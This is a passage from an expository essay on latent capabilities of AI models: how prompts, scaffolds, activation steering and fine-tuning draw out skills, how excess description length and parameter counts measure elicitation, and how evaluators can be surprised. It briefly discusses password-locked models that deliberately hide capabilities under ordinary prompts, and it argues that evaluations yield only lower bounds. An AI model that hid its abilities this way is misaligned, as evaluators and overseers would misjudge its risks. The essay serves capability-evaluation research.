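These experiments prove that a model can perform about as poorly as Pythia-1B under ordinary prompts while being capable of far better. They don't show how often this happens unintentionally, or that naturally hidden skills are as easy to recover. The researchers had trained the strong behavior into these models shortly before hiding it, which may have made it easier to recover. To check, they trained tiny 18-million-parameter models from scratch to be password-locked, on a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence. Unlocking these models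 took two to four times as many examples, though still a small number. Naturally hidden skills could be harder still to recover, because a real model's performance may depend on its context in much more complicated ways than whether a password is present.

### An image model that could draw more than it was asked for

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found an unplanned gap between what a small image generator could do and what ordinary testing showed. They trained it on tiny pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then tested whether it could combine blue with small to draw a small blue circle, which it had never seen. The prompts gave color and size as numbers rather than words.

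The researchers saved copies of the model during training and tried three ways of getting each copy to produce a small blue circle. The first was the ordinary prompt. The second exaggerated the color in the prompt, for example by changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). The third added the component that represents blue to the model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

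They repeated the training five times. With the ordinary prompt, some runs drew the right picture almost every time after about 8,000 steps, and the others never did. With either of the other methods, every run succeeded after about 6,000 steps. So for about 2,000 steps the model could draw small blue circles, but someone using the ordinary prompt would have concluded that it couldn't.

The interventions could not have supplied the whole skill of drawing the circle, because they failed on copies of the model saved before about 6,000 training steps. The evidence is stronger because one of them, exaggerating the color, changes only the prompt and leaves the inside of the model alone. It worked at about the same point in training as changing the activations did.

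In another experiment, the researchers removed the word "red" from half of the "red triangle" prompts during training and tested whether the model could draw a blue triangle. It succeeded with an exaggerated prompt after about 1,000 training steps, but with the ordinary prompt, three of the five runs were still failing after 2,000.

Most of this evidence comes from 32-pixel-wide pictures of colored shapes. Park and colleagues also trained a model on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, leaving out women in hats. Changing the model's activations could make it produce a woman in a hat from about 500,000 training steps, but ordinary prompts still did not work after 2 million. They hypothesize that generative models in general acquire skills before ordinary prompts reveal them, but they did not test this on language models.

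### Grammar and facts that a language model does not report

A tester can read the probabilities a language model assigns to words instead of asking it a question about the text. For example, the tester can check whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet".

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared reading a model's probabilities directly with asking it questions. They tested six models, including text-davinci-002, the model in the step-by-step experiment. The tests covered word prediction, plausibility (an archer releases an arrow, not an interview) and grammar, with three wordings of each question. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave results as good as or better than asking. The models that did better than chance at judging single sentences improved when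 the question showed them a good and a bad sentence together. In general, the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from simply predicting the next word.

Prompting sometimes worked better than direct measurement. In a small test in Chinese, text-davinci-003 gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability 60% of the time, but chose it about 80% of the time when asked. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do should therefore try both methods. Hu and Levy's prompts contained no worked examples, and adding some might have narrowed the gap between the methods.

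The linguist Roni Katzir argues instead that a language model's behavior directly reflects its competence. He says that a person who makes a slip of grammar can correct it given more time, but extra time doesn't help a model that computes the same probabilities whenever it gets the same text. Hu and Levy reply that worked examples or written reasoning can correct a model's errors too. They have good evidence for the narrower point that a wrong answer to a question about grammar does not show that the model lacks the grammar. But a model used for proofreading must be able to report its judgments, and assigning high probabilities to good sentences doesn't show that it can.

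In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that even a model's probabilities do not reveal. They put about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or whom somebody married, to three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the true one if it had not come up. They paired each right answer with each wrong one and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer got the higher score. With two phrasings of the right answer and 50 wrong answers, there are 100 pairs, and a scoring method that ranks 80 of them correctly gets 0.8.

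One study compared scores based on a model's output probabilities with scores from a simple classifier that reads its activations. The classifier revealed 40% more knowledge on average, though the figure was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries.

The researchers had trained the classifier on other questions, so it is unlikely to have learned these particular facts. But they included the true answer among the names it ranked, so the result shows only that the model's activations can distinguish the author's name from wrong ones. Under the working definition, the latent capability is recognizing the answer. The experiment does not show whether any admissible procedure would get the model to state it.

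### A "yes" that fades before the output

A prompt can also make a nearly invisible signal show in a model's text. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, could detect tampering with its activations. While the model processed the start of a conversation, they added a pattern corresponding to a concept, such as bread or death, to its activations. They then stopped adding it and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

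When the prompt gave a plain explanation of the experiment, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. An evaluator who only read the model's answers would need tens of thousands of them to notice the difference. The researchers then added to the prompt a document that explained how a model's earlier activations can affect its later ones and quoted a paper in which Anthropic's models had sometimes detected injections. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. The document was the same in both cases, so the model could not have learned from it whether there was an injection.

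The researchers also converted the activations at each of the model's 64 layers into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. A signal for "yes" appeared at about layer 48, was strongest around layer 60, and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues don't know why it dropped. Training on human feedback may have made the model less likely to claim unusual abilities, or such claims may simply be rare in the text it learned from.

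The injection hardly changed the model's answers to questions with obvious answers, and random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, which suggests that the injection doesn't just make the model more erratic. But it did shift the answers to some confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by as much as 25.8 percentage points, compared with 39.1 for the question about injections. Better evidence comes from asking the model to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. With the best prompt for this task, and with its choice read from a late layer, the model identified "programming" almost every time and "death" and "truth" more than 85% of the time, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

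A rate of 39.9% is far from reliable. Accuracy reached 84%, where chance is 50%, with another prompt that asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed especially salient and included a block of meaningless filler text. But a model might answer that question correctly only because traces of the concept were still affecting it, without detecting any tampering. The document that helped the smaller model also cut the accuracy of a larger one, Llama-3.3-70B, from 75.2% to 37.9%. An evaluator who had settled on that document as the best prompt would have underestimated the larger model.

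### Step-by-step reasoning without the prompt

Changing a model's activations can also substitute for the step-by-step prompt. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that differed between step-by-step and direct prompts, and tested which of these raised accuracy on training problems. They then boosted the chosen feature only while the model produced its first token.

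With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a direct prompt, nudging the features once at the start raised accuracy on GSM8K (the longer arithmetic word problems) from 24.5% to 73.3%. A step-by-step prompt gave 79.3%. The weights were the same throughout. The nudge made the model write out more of its working, and the average answer grew from 17 tokens to 83. Suppressing the features lowered accuracy even when the prompt asked for steps.

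Neither a boost to one feature nor the prompt "Let's think step by step" contains any arithmetic. The similar gains from two such different triggers are good evidence that both set off something the model can already do. The gain depended on the task. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same boost barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's score, from 28.7% to 28.2%, and the step-by-step prompt lowered it to 20.7%.

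### The 2023 review of enhancements

Few people who use a model can change its activations, but anyone can write a prompt, and many can connect a model to tools. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues reviewed such techniques, which they called post-training enhancements, and sorted them into five types.

| Type | Example from the review | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
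|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, math and dates | About the same |
| Prompting | Worked examples that show the reasoning | About 9 on some arithmetic tests | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | A program that makes GPT-3.5 try, test and revise many pieces of code | More than 10 on a coding test | About 80 times |
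| Choosing among solutions | A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a math test | About 200 times |
| Better data | Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About the same |

The "compute-equivalent gain" puts all of these on one scale. It is *C*′/*C*, where *C* is the amount of computation used to train a model that reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and *C*′ is the amount a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score.

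Google's PaLM models provide an example. On GSM8K, the version with 62 billion parameters did better with worked reasoning in its prompt than the version with 540 billion did without it. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each token of training text, and both models trained on 780 billion tokens:

- 62-billion model: 6 × (62 × 10⁹) × (780 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.9 × 10²³ operations
- 540-billion model: 6 × (540 × 10⁹) × (780 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

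The ratio is about 8.7, which the review rounds to 9, so changing the prompt helped at least as much as training with about nine times the computation.

Most of the enhancements in the review had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. These figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took the numbers from papers whose authors had an interest in making their techniques look good. The gain from step-by-step reasoning was also inflated, because the larger PaLM used for comparison was trained on too little text for its size. Davidson and colleagues got smaller gains with data from newer models. For one combination of math training and majority voting, their method gave a gain of 1.2 million, and they warn that some of these estimates seem implausibly high.

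A gain can also be high because extra training hardly helps on a particular test, which makes even a modest improvement look equivalent to an enormous amount of training. And the measure doesn't work for tasks that no model can do without tools. One system in the review used GPT-4 to plan chemical syntheses and controlled laboratory equipment that carried them out. A model without that equipment couldn't handle liquids, however much extra training it had.

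The review covers GPT-3, PaLM and the first GPT-4, and developers have since built many of the techniques it describes into their products. Its figures record the improvements people had found by 2023 and don't estimate how much improvement is left to find in current models.

### The same model in different scaffolds

More recent comparisons suggest that scaffolds still matter. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic claims about AI capabilities, cites a 2024 result from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR found that on some tasks that require a model to act over many steps, differences in elicitation mattered much more than the version of the model.

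In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a controlled test of this on five recent models. GAIA is a set of questions that an assistant can answer only by searching the web, reading files and combining what it finds. Each model attempted 139 questions three times in each of three scaffolds, although software faults spoiled some attempts. The baseline scaffold was a simple loop in which the model alternated between reasoning and acting. In the second, the same model played three roles, making a plan, carrying it out and reviewing the result. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan before following it.

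The gap was largest for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, whose best scaffold beat its worst by 28 percentage points on the harder questions. That figure excludes attempts affected by a particular software fault. Counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points, because the fault mostly affected the two scaffolds with plans. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points. On the harder questions, Opus gained more from the added structure than Anthropic's smaller models did, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds.

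A 28-point gap would be enough to change an evaluator's conclusions, but some of it may be due to better tools, because the baseline scaffold had a web browser while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Starace also ran the scaffolds side by side in one study, so the result shows how large an error an evaluator could make by choosing the wrong scaffold, not that somebody found a better one after the model's release.

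Starace cites an even larger difference from a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. The comparison isolates the effect of elicitation only if both scores come from the same version of the model, because Anthropic released two under that name in 2024, one in June and an improved one in October.

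### What was in the model and what somebody added

Gains from prompting are the field evidence most similar to the experiments with passwords and blue circles. When examples of worked reasoning on other problems raise PaLM's score, the model still has to solve the new problem itself, even if the examples help somewhat.

Toolformer is much weaker evidence, because a calculator did the arithmetic. The model chose when to call the calculator and what to enter, which it learned from fine-tuning. Similarly, in the chemistry system, GPT-4 may have been able to plan a synthesis all along, but only the whole system could carry one out.

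Choosing the best of 100 answers falls between these cases. The first model produces the right answer, but if it does so only rarely, the reliability comes from the second model that picks it out.

For Claude Opus 4.7, the answer depends on what caused the gap. If planning and reviewing caused it, the model wrote those plans and reviews itself, and the scaffold only prompted it to do so. If the different tools caused it, the system improved, but the model's own ability may have been the same in both. To find out, somebody would have to rerun all three scaffolds with identical tools.

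## Telling a capability drawn out from a capability added

When somebody gets a released model to do something new, they have usually given it some help, from a few extra words to a million training examples. If the help included the skill itself, it is wrong to say that the model could do the task all along and that only people's knowledge changed. Anyone defending that thesis therefore needs a way to tell when help starts to supply the skill.

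### From a reworded prompt to a scaffold

Suppose a model usually gives the wrong answer when people ask how much income tax somebody owes. Someone then asks it to list the person's income and deductions before working out the tax, and it is nearly always right, though its weights haven't changed. The new wording contains no tax rates, so the model must have learned them already. It had the capability before anyone reworded the question, just as text-davinci-002 could solve word problems.

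Suppose instead that rewording the prompt fails but adding three solved cases to it works. The cases may only show the model how to set out the calculation, but they also contain tax rates it could copy. A tester can check by using only solved cases about low earners. If the model still calculates high earners' tax correctly, it didn't get the top rate from the prompt. If it gets their tax wrong, it may have been copying the other rates too.

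A model that needs the whole tax handbook in its prompt could already work out tax from a handbook, but not from memory. Whether it "had the capability" depends on which task people mean. The difference may not matter to somebody who owns the handbook, but showing that a model can follow the handbook does not show that it knew the tax rules all along.

A model with a calculator still has to supply the calculation. If it enters 42,000 × 0.2 and the prompt didn't mention a 20% rate, both the rate and the way to apply it came from the model. It could therefore already set up the calculation without the calculator, even if it couldn't work out the result.

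Now give the model a year's accounts for a business, with thousands of receipts, far too many for one prompt. A scaffold feeds it the receipts in batches, stores its notes, shows it the relevant notes later and asks it to check the totals. If the model writes every note itself, all the tax knowledge comes from the model. The scaffold adds memory and keeps the work going, but with thousands of receipts those are a large part of what makes the job hard. It seems fair to say that the model could do each step all along, but couldn't do the whole job without somewhere to keep its notes. (Neither could most accountants.)

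One check is to put a much weaker model in the same scaffold. If it does nearly as well, most of the performance comes from the scaffold, as it did from the hand-written detectors in the security experiment by Riegler and colleagues. If the weaker model fails, the stronger one must be contributing something, though this doesn't show how much.

### Where the model ends

Another approach is to decide what belongs to the model before asking what it can do. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), which also proposed the conditional analysis of abilities, gives the rule that anything that stays the same in every test may as well count as part of the model.

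Under the rule, Harding and Sharadin count the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, as a background condition because it can vary between evaluations. Developers train a language model with one particular tokenizer, but researchers have raised models' scores on a set of abstract puzzles by cutting up the text differently. Harding and Sharadin call the decision to count the tokenizer this way "largely conventional" and think people should pick whichever convention is most useful for evaluating models.

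They also think that when software chains a model's outputs together in complex ways, it seems appropriate to treat the result as a new model. On this view, whoever built the scaffold for the business accounts made a new model that could do more, but learned nothing about what the old model could do alone, so the thesis doesn't apply.

That is a reasonable way to name systems, but complexity is a poor guide to where a skill came from. One line of code that sends every question to a commercial tax program supplies all the tax knowledge, while ten thousand lines that only store and retrieve the model's notes supply none. Oddly, the rule about fixed features would also count a calculator as part of the model if every evaluator provided one, until somebody ran a test without it. This does no harm as long as people say what they are holding fixed. If that is the architecture and weights, a calculator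 counts as help no matter how many evaluators provide one.

### Why ten training examples are only indirect evidence

Harding and Sharadin hold that fine-tuning always produces a new model, and that it is no different in kind from training a new model that starts from the old one's weights. Still, they take it as indirect evidence that the original model already had an ability if fine-tuning for the task needs very little computation compared with the original training. They suggest that the amount of computation needed could measure how hard the ability was to elicit.

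It is indirect evidence because the old model has the latent capability only if some procedure would bring it out without changing the weights. It is often safe to guess that one would, since somebody could put the same ten examples in the prompt, but there may be no prompt that has the same effect as the training. "Very little computation" is also a loose standard for a large model, because even 1% of an enormous training run can be enough to teach the model a great deal.

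The number of examples can also be misleading. A single example often unlocked the models that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked with a password, but it is also enough to teach a model a new fact, such as somebody's phone number. Ten solved tax cases might contain every rate the model was missing. Success after a few examples is therefore good evidence of an existing skill only when the model would otherwise have had a lot to learn.

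Comparing models helps show whether a capability was drawn out or added. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning on as few as 29 solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct recovered substantial reasoning performance. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions became better at predicting the text of such solutions, but their reasoning performance improved little or got worse. If the 29 solutions contained the skill, the smaller models should have gained more from them. The same argument applies to text-curie-001 and the step-by-step sentence, but it is a little weaker here because a larger model may also learn new things from fewer examples.

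Training a model on a million examples usually teaches it something new, but the developer might have used a million when ten would have been enough to draw out a capability the model already had. To find out, someone has to look at how the model improved during training.

### Excess description length

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) proposes a measure based on this idea. The measure starts from the loss, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer (the "label"). On a question with four options, a model that guesses gives the correct one a probability of 1/4, so its loss is 2 bits. Raising that probability to 87% lowers the loss to 0.2 bits.

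To calculate the excess description length, or EDL, researchers show the model the training examples one at a time. They record the loss on each label *before* the model learns from it, train the model on that example, and go on to the next. After training, they measure the average loss on fresh examples. They subtract this final loss from each of the recorded losses and add up the differences:

EDL = (ℓ₁ − *L*) + (ℓ₂ − *L*) + … + (ℓₙ − *L*)

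Here ℓ₁ is the loss on the first label, ℓₙ is the loss on the last, and *L* is the final test loss.

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one by one, in a code that uses fewer bits for answers the model gives a higher probability, and after each answer they both train their copies in the same way. The bits she sends add up to the sum of the ℓs. With the fully trained model, sending an equally long list of new answers would take only *n* × *L* bits. The difference is the information the model has learned and can use on new questions. If the answers are random, learning them can't help with new questions, so the EDL is about zero even if the model memorizes every answer it saw.

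Two hypothetical models start out guessing on four-option questions, with a loss of 2 bits per label, and both finish training on 1,000 labels with a loss of 0.2 bits. The quick model's loss drops to 0.2 bits after ten labels, while the steady model's loss falls by the same small amount with each label.

| | Quick model | Steady model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per label before training | 2 bits | 2 bits |
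| Loss per label after 1,000 labels | 0.2 bits | 0.2 bits |
| EDL after 1,000 labels | 10 × 1.8 = 18 bits | about 1,000 × 0.9 = 900 bits |
| EDL per label, if training stops at 100 labels | 0.18 bits | about 0.09 bits |
| EDL per label, if training continues to 1,000 | 0.018 bits | about 0.9 bits |

The quick model's loss is 1.8 bits above its final value on ten labels and equal to it on the rest. The steady model's loss falls steadily from 1.8 bits above its final value to that value, averaging 0.9 bits above it. The steady model has therefore absorbed 50 times as much information to reach the same score. The natural explanation is that the quick model already had the skill and only had to learn that it was wanted, while the steady model had to learn the skill itself.

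The last two rows of the table show another sign, which is how the EDL per label changes as the training set grows. Donoway and colleagues expect it to fall if fine-tuning is drawing out a capability, because the later examples add almost nothing. If fine-tuning is teaching a capability, it may rise for a while. They compare this to collecting coupons. If a task involves 100 equally common concepts and the model needs an example of each, it will need about 520 random examples on average, and until then it can't answer some questions.

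Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has limits. The answer to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and a model that could give any of these may need only one example to see which kind of answer people want. If there are 1,024 possible rules and only one fits the example, that example removes 10 bits of uncertainty, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But a yes-or-no label adds at most 1 bit to the EDL on average. So the model's behavior can change a lot even when the EDL is low. Such a change counts as drawing out a capability only if the model could already follow the rule that the example picked out.

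Learning the answer format can also look like learning the skill. If the training answers all begin "The answer is", a model that gives those words low probability will start with a high loss, which will drop sharply after a few examples without the model getting any better at the questions. To avoid this, Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

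A more serious problem for the thesis is that EDL depends on how the researchers train the model. A model that changes its weights only slightly after each example will improve slowly even if it had the skill from the start. The quick model and the steady model could start with the same weights and differ only in the size of their training steps. So the figures 18 and 900 depend on the training method as well as the model. They can support a claim about what was in the weights only if the researchers trained both models the same way, and even then a model might have a skill and still be slow to show it.

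The best support for the measure comes from cases where the researchers knew whether a model had the skill. In a preview of their experiments, Donoway and colleagues describe teaching models multiplication in ordinary symbols before fine-tuning them on the task they wanted to measure. With this preparation, the models needed about a tenth to a hundredth as much information to learn the task, and the pattern changed from one typical of teaching to one typical of elicitation. The full set of experiments used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a 1-billion-parameter model called TinyStories.

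*Bits That Count* reports the same contrast for arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Drawing out an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably. In many cases, a few bits from one example unlocked much of a model's best performance. As with the password-locked models, the measure may not work as well for skills that models picked up by accident from huge amounts of text.

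### How few numbers have to change

Researchers can also limit how many of a model's parameters training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* describes experiments that trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. If the original scored 20% and the fully fine-tuned model 80%, for example, recovering half the gap would mean scoring 50%. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions. The share recovered followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters grew, across different kinds of task, model families and sizes, including reasoning models.

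Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters can store no more than 400 bytes. It is hard to see how a broad skill could fit in that space, so most of the skill must already have been in the other parameters. However, "up to half" is the best result, and the gap that remains after training 100 parameters might include things the model had to learn.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further, using reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers. These numbers set how far to move many of the model's weights at once along directions that come from its own weight matrices. They take up 26 bytes, about as much as the text "Let's think step by step", and raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, the longer arithmetic word problems, from 76% to 91%. When the researchers trained 13 numbers on written solutions instead, the model reached only 83%.

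Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may have already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. Training the 13 parameters would then be similar to using the step-by-step prompt. Some of the gain may have another source, since elsewhere in the same paper the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K without this training, which would leave much less room for improvement. The result on harder problems is more convincing. Over six math tests, training 13 parameters raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion. However, all the tests were in math, and Llama models needed around ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for similar results. Qwen may also have seen similar problems in its original training.

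The number of trained parameters can't replace EDL as a measure, because the amount of information each parameter can absorb varies. Donoway and colleagues found that training a small set of parameters starts to fall behind full fine-tuning once each has to absorb too much information. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation but more than 1 bit for teaching, and nobody has a good theory of why. At those rates, the quick model's 18 bits would need between 180 and 1,800 parameters and the steady model's 900 bits would need at most about 900, so parameter counts alone might not distinguish the two models.

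### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on a huge scale. A model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Since the model writes all the attempts itself, the training could be drawing out what it can already do. But Go programs trained in a similar way discovered strategies nobody had taught them.

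Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, the original model should catch up when it gets enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that the trained models did better on math, coding and visual problems with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva math test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9% with 128 attempts per problem.

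Some of the original models' correct answers could have been lucky guesses, so the researchers read the original model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, it had written at least one solution with correct reasoning. They also point out that 128 or 1,024 attempts are well within practical reach, unlike the astronomical number that a model like UNIFORM would need.

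*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise argues that this kind of training can stop a model from finding solutions that it sometimes found before. Reinforcement learning may therefore remove latent capabilities as well as draw them out.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why the method has trouble with problems that a model never solves. A common version of it makes a group of attempts at each problem and gives each attempt a reward *r* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. How strongly training encourages an attempt depends on its "advantage":

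advantage = (*r* − average reward of the group) / (spread of rewards in the group + a tiny constant)

If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. Across five models and three math tests, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. Cai and colleagues then added a few solutions written by a teacher model for 20 problems near the edge of what the model could do. Three rounds of the whole process raised the share by 9.8 points over the original models.

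This looks like teaching because the solutions came from a teacher, and Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's solutions could extend what a model can solve. Yet the models were trained on only 60 solutions, which suggests they were close to having the ability already, even though their 256 failed attempts suggest they lacked it.

There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can add a capability without a teacher's help during that stage. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that learned to write formal specifications, which are exact statements of what a program should do. Its developers first fine-tuned it on examples and then used reinforcement learning. On a test of about 300 problems, the final model solved 88.2% within 8 attempts, while the earlier version solved 85.7% within 256. With 256 attempts each, only the final model solved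 33 of the problems, and only the earlier version solved 1. The gap between them narrowed from 13.0 to 10.6 percentage points between 128 and 256 attempts, so the earlier version might have solved some of the 33 with more attempts. But the gap also narrowed partly because the final model had few unsolved problems left.

These results may not conflict. Models see an enormous amount of ordinary math in their original training, and probably much less formal specification. *AuXSpec* cites an earlier finding that long reinforcement learning adds most where the starting model is weak. What a model learns from problems it sometimes solves might also help it with problems it has never solved, even though it learns nothing from the failures themselves. EDL can't yet settle the question, because Donoway and colleagues have worked it out only for training on labeled examples.

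Part of the dispute is about what "can solve" means. Suppose the original model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, which gives it about a 23% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 50% per attempt, two people who agree on these numbers can still disagree about whether the solution was there all along or the model has become able to solve the problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* places such problems at the frontier of what the model is learning. On the working definition, one success in 1,000 isn't enough, so the original model would have had the capability only if a better prompt could have made it solve the problem reliably.

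### What kind of boundary this is

The boundary is partly a matter of convention. People can decide whether a scaffold belongs to the model, as they can decide whether a flash belongs to a camera. This choice settles only what they are talking about. Once they agree on a particular set of weights, they can test whether it gives the right tax for high earners when the prompt doesn't mention the top rate. The result doesn't depend on convention, so the thesis is not simply true or false by definition.

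Once the weights are settled, the difference between drawing out a capability and adding one is a matter of degree. Nobody has found a number of prompt words, bits or parameters at which drawing out ends and teaching begins. The experiments with EDL show that typical cases of each can be far apart, but a model can also already have part of the ability a task requires and learn the rest from the examples.

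A sharp boundary would suit the thesis best, because each late discovery would then be either something the model could do all along or something people had added. If the boundary is graded, "it could do it all along" is often incomplete unless it includes the help the model needed, as in "it could work out tax all along, given the handbook". A reworded prompt helps so little that the thesis is true even without mentioning it. With a scaffold that keeps notes, the thesis is true of the steps but not of the whole job. After fine-tuning on a million examples, the claim that the original model could do the task all along is unjustified unless the training record shows that it needed almost none of them.

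## Surprise as a fact about what evaluators knew

If a fixed model does something new, and the help it got didn't supply the skill, then what changed is which procedures people have tried. Two scores make this exact. The *demonstrated score* is the best share of queries the model gets right under any admissible procedure that people have tried by a certain date. The *latent score* is the best share it would get right under any admissible procedure at all. With *D*ₜ for the admissible procedures tried by date *t*, and *S*, *M*, *T* and *A* as before:

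demonstrated score at *t* = highest *S*(*M*, *E*, *T*) for any *E* in *D*ₜ

latent score = highest *S*(*M*, *E*, *T*) for any *E* in *A*

The demonstrated score can only rise, because people keep adding procedures to *D*ₜ and a longer list can't have a lower maximum. The latent score stays put, because nothing in its definition depends on the date. On MultiArith, better prompts raised the demonstrated score of text-davinci-002 to 82.0%, and bad ones didn't lower it. The latent score was at least that high from the day OpenAI finished training the model. (Somebody who repeats a test with fresh questions may get a lower number, but that only corrects an estimate of *S*.)

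A test result is a lower bound on the latent score. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do, but not upper bounds. An evaluator has to use judgment to estimate how far the latent score exceeds the test result, and an elicitation surprise happens when the demonstrated score rises further than the evaluator thought likely.

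### Five failed tests and one discovery

Suppose an evaluator, Ana, wants to know whether a new model can find a certain kind of security flaw. (The numbers here are invented.) Based on similar models, she thinks there is a 30% chance that it can. She has a test that reveals the skill 60% of the time if the model has it, and never if the model lacks it. She runs the test, and the model fails.

Out of 1,000 models like this one, 300 would have the skill and 700 would lack it. The test would miss the skill in 40% of the 300, or 120 models. Those 120 would fail along with the 700 that lack the skill, so the probability that this model has the skill is now 120/820, or about 15%.

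Ana runs four more tests, with different questions, and the model fails them all. She treats the five failures as independent, so only 300 × 0.4⁵, or about 3, of the 300 capable models would fail every time. Roughly 703 models would then have failed all five tests, 3 of them capable, and her probability that the model is capable drops to about 0.4%.

Her colleague Ben sees the same results but notices that all five tests asked for the flaw outright and gave the model no room to work through the program. He suspects that whatever made the first test miss the skill would make the others miss it too. If he is right, the 120 capable models that fail one test fail all five, so the later failures provide no new evidence. His probability stays at about 15%.

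A year later, a user finds a prompt that gets the same model to find the flaws reliably. Information theory measures the surprise of an event as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability someone assigned to it beforehand. Heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit of surprise. Learning that the model has the skill carries about 7.8 bits for Ana, nearly as much as eight heads in a row, but only 2.8 bits for Ben.

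The model, the tests and the discovery were the same for both evaluators, so the 5-bit difference comes entirely from what they assumed about how the failures were related. The starting probability also matters. An evaluator who started at 5% instead of 30% and saw a single failure would be at about 2%, and the discovery would carry 5.6 bits of surprise. The size of a surprise therefore reflects the evaluator's assumptions and can't by itself show that the model changed.

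These assumptions can still be right or wrong. If Ana's method is sound, about one in 230 of the skills she gives a 0.4% chance of being present should turn out to be there. One late discovery could be bad luck, but if one in ten of those skills turns up later, she should stop treating her tests as independent.

Surprise also depends on the model. People are less likely to be surprised by a model that scores the same however they prompt it. The scores of text-davinci-002 varied a lot with the prompt. That sensitivity to prompts is a property of the weights, but it was there before anyone knew about it, and an evaluator who had expected it would have been less surprised.

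### Why separate testers miss the same things

Ben's assumption is as extreme as Ana's, because five tests rarely fail for exactly the same reason. Reliability engineers, who have to work out how often a machine and its backup will break down together, have a formula for the cases in between. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply it to AI systems that audit other AI systems. Adapted to Ana's tests, it uses γ for the chance that one common cause makes every test miss the skill, and *q* for the chance that a test misses it when the common cause is absent:

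probability that all *k* tests miss = γ + (1 − γ) × *q*ᵏ

As *k* grows, the second term shrinks toward zero but γ does not change. If half of the misses in Ana's test have a common cause, γ is 0.2 and *q* is 0.25, which together give the same 40% chance of a miss on one test.

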